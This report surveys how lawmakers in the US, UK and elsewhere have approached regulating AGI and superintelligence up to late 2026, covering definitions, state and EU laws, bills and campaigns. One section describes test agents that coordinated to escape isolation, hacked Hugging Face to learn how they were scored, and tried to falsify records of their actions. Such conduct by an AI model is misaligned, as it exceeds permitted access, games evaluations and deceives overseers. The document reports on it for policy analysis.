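# Regulating artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: why policymakers have avoided the subject, and the arguments for and against acting early

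## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what regulating them could involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), many of the largest AI organisations hope to build human-level AI within a decade. For years few lawmakers would discuss rules for such systems, but that began to change in 2026. Since then, the debate has been about whether to make rules before the systems exist and how strict those rules should be.

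### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI, even among the companies trying to build it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects several of their definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says it is commonly understood to mean matching human performance at all tasks. An AI that equalled office workers without surpassing them would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. An AI that did everything well except plan a long project would not meet the definition Suleyman describes.

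Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contractual test under which nobody could declare AGI until ChatGPT had generated $100 billion in profit. Elon Musk, however, claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already a form of AGI.

None of the company definitions specifies which human an AGI should be compared with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, they require a system to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays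 the board game Go better than any person, don't qualify because they excel in only one domain.

Lawmakers have used a lower bar, so people who say they oppose superintelligence may have quite different systems in mind. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers systems that surpass humans in most domains, or that could threaten or displace the federal government. The bill would therefore ban a system somewhat better than people at most things, which Genewein and colleagues would place between AGI and superintelligence.

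A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as new ones are released, but US state legislatures have defined the term by a fixed amount of training computation, more than 10²⁶ operations.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research yields faster and better systems and makes it possible to run more of them, and those systems speed up the research again. The growth rate is constant in ordinary exponential growth, but in this loop it could rise as capability rises, which in theory leads to infinite growth in finite time. Nobody expects that to happen, because physical systems run into shortages and diminishing returns well before then, and the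 curve flattens into an S. But the automation of AI research has only just begun, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when these limits would slow growth. This is awkward for a legislature because the time between AGI and superintelligence could be long or very short.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. It doesn't require superintelligence. A system of middling ability would qualify if it copied itself onto computers its developer couldn't reach and did harm there. The idea is already in American law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a kind the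 act lists, one of which is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

### Why general capability is an awkward thing to regulate

Regulators can test a drug or a braking system against its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same system drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about viruses, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. Under the Illinois definition, a "foundation model", the broader class to which frontier models belong, must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Developers can't fully predict what a model will do either, because its abilities come from training, and they discover many of them by testing the finished model. Fletcher and Khan point out that benchmarks mostly measure performance on well-specified tasks, such as exam questions and coding problems, while people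 show much of their intelligence where goals conflict and information is missing. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a situation nobody thought to test. A law that listed forbidden uses would miss those discovered later, and a law against "dangerous capability" in general would require someone to define the term.

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is a problem of when to regulate a technology. Nobody can write good rules early on, because the technology's effects are still unknown. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it and it is hard to change.

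In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the dilemma to explain why the company at first supported only disclosure laws. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form wasn't, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He now considers the risks definite enough for binding regulation. Others draw the opposite lesson from the dilemma, and choosing between the two views partly means choosing among quite different kinds of rule.

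### The range of possible rules

From the mildest to the strictest, the main options work as follows.

1. Disclosure: developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and remain free to release what they like.
2. Mandatory testing: a qualified outside party must test each model for named dangers.
3. Approval before release: a model may not reach the public until a government body has reviewed it.
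4. Pacing: a rule deliberately slows gains in capability so that safety work and testing keep up, without stopping development.
5. Pause: development above a stated level stops for a time, usually until some condition is met.
6. Prohibition: the law bans the development of superintelligence, with no set end date.

The order is rough, since a two-week pause would burden a developer less than an approval system that spent a year on every model. Actual proposals also mix the categories. Amodei wants compulsory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He would also let the government block or reverse a release, on the model of the agency that certifies aircraft. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new federal body has a review process, and would permanently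 ban superintelligence.

An approval requirement can also be weaker than it sounds. The American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

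When a rule applies matters more than the exact ranking. Approval before release applies when a model is about to reach customers, but recursive self-improvement would happen earlier, inside the company, with models that no customer has used. A developer could comply fully with a release rule while using a much stronger, unreleased system to develop its successor. Pacing, a pause and a prohibition all apply to development itself, so people worried mainly about superintelligence tend to favour them. They are also harder to enforce, because an inspector can see a product launch far more easily than a training run.

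### What binds developers in December 2026

California and the European Union now impose binding duties on developers of frontier models. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal review is voluntary.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
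| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Documentation for all such models; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, with a new state office to oversee it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Close to California's, plus a yearly outside audit |
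| US federal review | Voluntary | Government access to some models for up to 30 days |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. The law firm Alston & Bird says New York's law follows it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which these fines are small.

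Illinois has the same deadlines and the same maximum fines. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it differs by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following the company's own safety framework. Nobody has to certify that the model is safe, so the act requires disclosure with outside verification, which is one step short of mandatory testing.

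The New York and Illinois acts both bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, and neither act lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. For anyone concerned with recursive self-improvement, a more useful provision requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This gives officials some information about systems the public hasn't seen, but no power to stop them.

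The EU's AI Act goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2025 code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, includes loss of control among the risks to assess.

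The United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, the framework cannot be read as authority for any compulsory licence or preclearance. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House still hadn't published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

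Federal action could also weaken the state laws through preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making their own rules on a subject. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Congress had not passed a statute overriding those laws by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

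Neither the four laws nor the June order imposes a duty that mentions superintelligence. The laws cover some of the same dangers under terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk", and they would apply to a superintelligent system as they would to any other large model. The June order is mostly about cybersecurity.

The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, rather than a class of systems beyond human ability. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. A second order that day, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), put an AI chatbot on America.gov to help people find government services, and the new term covers that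 chatbot too. Also that day, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments to internal monitoring, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards. The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

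## How much lawmakers have said about superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers have heard public warnings about superintelligence since at least 2023, but few took up the subject before the summer of 2026. Then AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, a researcher's resignation letter spread widely online, and dozens of members of Congress made proposals. Congress had passed none of these proposals by 5 December 2026.

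### Warnings and a summit in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and several hundred researchers.

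Governments responded mostly by holding meetings. The UN Security Council discussed AI for the first time in July 2023. China compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", while the United States was concerned about censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries signed a declaration that has no legal force. It listed "unintended issues of control" among the substantial risks and described understanding them better as urgent, according to a House of Lords Library briefing that quotes it.

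President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Its statement of purpose, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cites fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but not superintelligence. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on returning to office. A later fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

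### What members of Congress said before 2026

In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former AI company insiders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the public had not grasped how seriously the companies took the goal of building AGI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI might be only three years away. Blumenthal no longer spoke of the danger as mainly to jobs, and told the hearing that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction". An opinion piece in TIME the following month said policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a figure of speech before the hearing, and expressed hope that the testimony had changed that.

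Members went further in June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several of them. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, cited a witness's testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats, and asked whether a country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system and leave the whole world to deal with it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

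The hearing was still mainly about competition with China, as Transformer notes. In May the House had approved, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then removed it from the bill a few days after the hearing.

The people quoted from these hearings are a handful of the 535 members of Congress, but a model-assisted survey of all members gives a rough idea of the rest. The survey used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.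 About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, scored as taking AGI seriously.

Those 20 or so were split almost evenly between the parties, but most of the members who scored highest on concern about human extinction were Democrats. Some took AGI seriously without wanting to restrain it, and the author describes about a third of the group as worried only or mostly about losing a race to China. Three of the members most concerned with safety have some technical training: Bill Foster was a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies.

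The author warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, that politicians change their positions constantly, and that an AI wrote much of the survey's code. Claude got at least one quotation slightly wrong. GPT-4o's scores looked reasonable in spot checks.

Some of the entries also seem to rest on weak evidence. One congressman is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which a person could easily say without expecting AGI. On the other hand, a web search can't find views that members haven't expressed, or have expressed only in closed briefings. The survey is good evidence that few members talked about AGI, but it is too imprecise to show whether there were 15 or 40, and none of the quoted statements concerns the events of 2026.

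### The Hugging Face break-in

By June 2026, the federal government had begun to intervene in frontier AI, mainly because of hacking. Besides the order on voluntary review, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted the controls at the end of June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law that month.

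In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found a place to leave each other messages, and got onto the internet. On 11 July they began a large attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gaining control of some of its servers and copying private data. Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

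Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their aim seems to have been mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. Agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

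OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could redact confidential information, and the investigation did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own network. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. The broad findings agree with OpenAI's account, but that account drew partly on the same investigation.

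It would be wrong to treat the incident as a small-scale case of superintelligence. The agents were good at hacking and very persistent, but they were chasing a test score, and the incident fell short of a lasting loss of control because OpenAI could stop them once its staff understood what was happening. The time that took is less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff connected the activity on their network to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the large attack began. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity as early as 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the testing could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Lawmakers, who had until then heard about AI evading its developers mostly as a prediction, now had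 a case they could investigate.

### September 2026

Two House bills on advanced AI followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, though one of them grew out of the draft published in June. The alarm was greater in September, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*).

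Saunders had given the Senate a similar warning two years earlier, with far less effect. This time members of both parties responded within a day, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the situation "scary stuff". Cruz also shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that campaign on AI risk. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

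On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

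The main bills from these months vary widely in how directly they address superintelligence. The table draws on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Hajdari, and, for the introduction of the ban, Global News.

| Bill | Sponsors | Date in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced 23 July | Require outside assessments of developers; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
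| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced 23 July | Make developers keep a working way to shut down advanced systems |
| Bill on automated AI research | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Introduced by 9 September | Have a federal standards agency monitor how AI is used to develop AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Announced 9 September | Have the same agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
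| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Announced 3 September, introduced 23 September | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

Only the last is about superintelligence itself. The Whitesides and Harrigan bill is about recursive self-improvement but would only have the government monitor it. The other three would apply to systems that exist now, and their sponsors could support them without having any opinion on superintelligence.

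Congress had little time for any of this. WLRN noted at the time that the House had only the week of 14 September before it broke until after the midterm elections. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. The month ended with the voluntary accord at the White House and no new federal law.

### The midterms and after

In October 2026 the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The name reflects the administration's new use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

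The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. It's hard to know how many of them were thinking about superintelligence, because the question combined AI with data centers, which are unpopular for their use of power and water. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. In a more relevant poll from September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

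More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Those duties would bring the bill much closer to addressing superintelligence, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Several other drafts were circulating in early December, and AP found no consensus on which ideas a final law might contain. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

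### Outside the United States

Britain has talked about loss of control for longer than most countries. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in October 2025 the head of MI5 raised the possibility of AI systems that evade human control. More than 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence. Yet the government had not published an AI bill by January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. Canada did introduce a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which dealt with "high-impact" systems and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

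Although the EU already has binding law on AI, some members of the European Parliament joined Nobel laureates and former heads of state in September 2025 in asking governments to agree by 2026 on binding international "red lines" for AI (Armangau, 2025, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*). A year later, the EU and 20 governments adopted a joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Australia's parliament received an AI kill switch bill the same month, when Australians also learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June.

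A speaker at the United Nations Security Council named loss of human control as a risk in September 2025, according to the meeting record. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei addressed the Council in person, and Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. But he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to continue talking about AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

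### Mentioning, proposing and passing

Many politicians still don't mention superintelligence, even though mentioning it commits them to nothing. In the speeches that Hendrix summarises from that week at the UN, Ursula von der Leyen spoke about children, Emmanuel Macron about computing power and independence from the two superpowers, and the prime minister of Bangladesh about a widening digital divide. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to deal with child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Mentions have also become harder to count because, with the new official wording, a word search of federal documents would show more of them even if interest had not grown.

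Proposing a rule takes more commitment, because a bill has to state whom it binds and what they must do. Many lawmakers had proposed rules by December 2026, but nearly all of their proposals concern testing, reporting or shutting down current models. Few members of Congress have publicly called for a ban on superintelligence.

The federal effort has stalled before passing a law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills split off from Obernolte and Trahan's draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to a different committee and was still waiting for a hearing. States have moved faster. In the month that the House recessed, California enacted two more laws, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI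 auditors. Under the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, Congress would take over frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois, whereas Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

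## Why most lawmakers have avoided the subject

Politicians, campaigners and AI researchers have offered half a dozen overlapping explanations for lawmakers' long silence on superintelligence, and each is probably true of some lawmakers. Few members of any legislature spoke about the subject before the summer of 2026. Many members of Congress now do, but Congress has passed no law on it since then, and the reasons for the earlier silence may not explain why.

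### Little time and few technical staff

A legislator deals with dozens of subjects and relies on a small staff to prepare for each. If nobody on the staff knows much about AI, the legislator hears about it only when someone outside the office raises it.

Some of the best first-hand evidence comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Staff often said they wanted to learn more but had no time, and one thought ChatGPT was good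 only for chicken recipes.

Congress used to have its own technology specialists. From 1972, its Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports for committees, until Congress abolished it in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, company briefings, lobbyists and outside fellowships now provide much of the expertise Congress lost. A team at the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, took on some of the old work in 2019 and has grown to more than 100 people. Samuel Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says congressional staff ask for help knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI."

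Legislators write bills about AI even when they don't understand the technology. By Transformer's count, they introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 American states in part of 2026 alone. Their lack of expertise may push them towards harms they already understand, such as what chatbots do to children. The survey of Congress described earlier fits this idea, since three of the members most concerned with safety had technical training. But three people is a very small sample, and the training may not explain their concern. The congressman who enrolled in a machine learning degree in his seventies was presumably already interested in the subject.

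Even a well-staffed politician has to rank AI against every other problem. In a 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined a senior policymaker's morning in which there is a land war in Europe, the trading system is under strain, the United States and China seem headed for a collision, and a classified briefing lists seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a doctorate arrives and says that something like a god will emerge from the computer industry in two years and may kill everyone. Clark thinks people who believe this often don't realise how crazy they sound.

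### Fear of looking foolish

This kind of embarrassment can sustain itself. A politician who takes the warning seriously notices that colleagues say nothing, assumes they would scoff, and keeps quiet too, which gives them another reason to stay silent. If that is what happened, supporters should have been very hard to find at first and much easier to find once a few had spoken up.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers the 140 introductory briefings that ControlAI gave from September 2024 to February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and the other 14 were for staff only. Of the sample, 42% sat in the Commons, 35% in the Lords and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

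ControlAI asked the people it met to support a short public statement calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The staffers and MPs who saw it early on all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. Finding the first ten was slow. Support then grew steadily with each briefing, and once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

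In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author count 125 supporters of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026 and compare it with eight other campaigns in Britain. They rank it among the fastest and cheapest, since only about three ControlAI staff worked on UK parliamentarians. The assessment is not fully independent. The writers disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and that they let ControlAI comment on the draft.

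Their comparison also looks less favourable to ControlAI when only MPs are counted. Of the 125 lawmakers, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. However, that campaign started with a famous issue and a sympathetic press, whereas ControlAI had to explain its subject from scratch.

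ControlAI is a campaign describing its own success, and its sample is limited to people who agreed to a meeting. The 125 supporters were about 9% of all UK parliamentarians. They signed a statement milder than ControlAI's own position, calling for regulation that the governing party had already promised, so a signature isn't evidence that the signer wants a ban. The faster growth after the first 40 or 50 supporters also has other possible explanations. Sexualised deepfakes became a political scandal during the same months, more constituents were writing to their MPs, and García Martínez was getting better at the pitch.

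Still, the early advice was wrong, and ControlAI overcame the problem. García Martínez found that telling a politician "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on the campaigner. Handing over the list of scientists and company heads who had said so worked better, partly because the politician could repeat it to others. Politicians who feared sounding foolish would respond well to having prominent people to cite, but so would those who simply hadn't known about the issue.

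Members of Congress reacted far more strongly to Coxon's warning than to Saunders's, and by then they had a real incident to cite.

### Nothing obvious for one member to do

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask García Martínez, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An MP can press a council about a missing bus service, but has no similar way to influence a training run in California. Others were more defeatist and said that a country unable to get suicide videos off the internet could hardly manage something this powerful. ControlAI has since tried to suggest next steps earlier in its meetings.

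Signing the statement was one such step. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs took another by proposing an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on what could cause one, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared.

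American lawmakers have also proposed off switches. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a measure similar to the House's kill switch bill. A legislator can write an off switch into a bill and explain it in a sentence. The lack of an obvious way to regulate superintelligence therefore explains fairly well why lawmakers propose the measures they do, and why so few of those measures address superintelligence directly.

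Lawmakers' inability to solve the problem alone is a weaker explanation of why they said nothing about it, since politicians often talk about wars and recessions that none of them can end alone. But on those subjects they can usually repeat their party's existing position, while a member who raised superintelligence in 2024 mostly had to come up with one.

### No visible reward for preventing a disaster

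Clark then supposes that the policymaker does everything asked of them. They have prevented or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and only a minority of the rest expected. Nobody can tell whether the policy worked. The AI expert who asked for it thanks the policymaker and explains that it was the bare minimum. An ambitious politician would do better to work on a problem that is already hurting people.

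García Martínez saw some sign of this in Britain, where the deepfakes led parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. But in the United States, even visible victims have not been enough. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly. If Congress can't pass that bill, the lack of victims is probably not the main obstacle to a law on superintelligence.

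Politicians can also win votes by taking a popular position now, whether or not the disaster happens or anyone ever learns if the policy worked. How many votes they could win depends on what voters think, which the polls below address.

### Each side expecting the other to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, report that policymakers and the AI industry each rely on the other to deal with the risk. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that policymakers they meet in Washington often assume the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. They cite the head of Google, who put the underlying risk quite high but expected humanity to rally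 as it grew. García Martínez heard a similar assumption from a British parliamentarian, who was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

These anecdotes come from people with a strong view, and they mix two beliefs. Some politicians trusted the companies to keep superintelligence safe, while others didn't believe the companies were building it. In June 2025 a policy adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares that Congress, with some important exceptions, was in the second group. British parliamentarians sometimes told García Martínez that executives were exaggerating to attract investment. Disbelief seems more common, and it fits the 2024 TIME article that described Washington as dismissing AGI as marketing.

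Both beliefs became much harder to hold in 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, and the heads of the leading companies were publicly asking for more oversight, for reasons covered in the next section. Rahm Emanuel, who was President Obama's chief of staff after the financial crisis, told the Associated Press that no industry had ever come to him asking for regulation. Even so, some members still left the matter to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Trump to settle it by calling the AI executives in for a meeting, and the meeting that followed produced the voluntary accord.

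### A survey of national security practitioners

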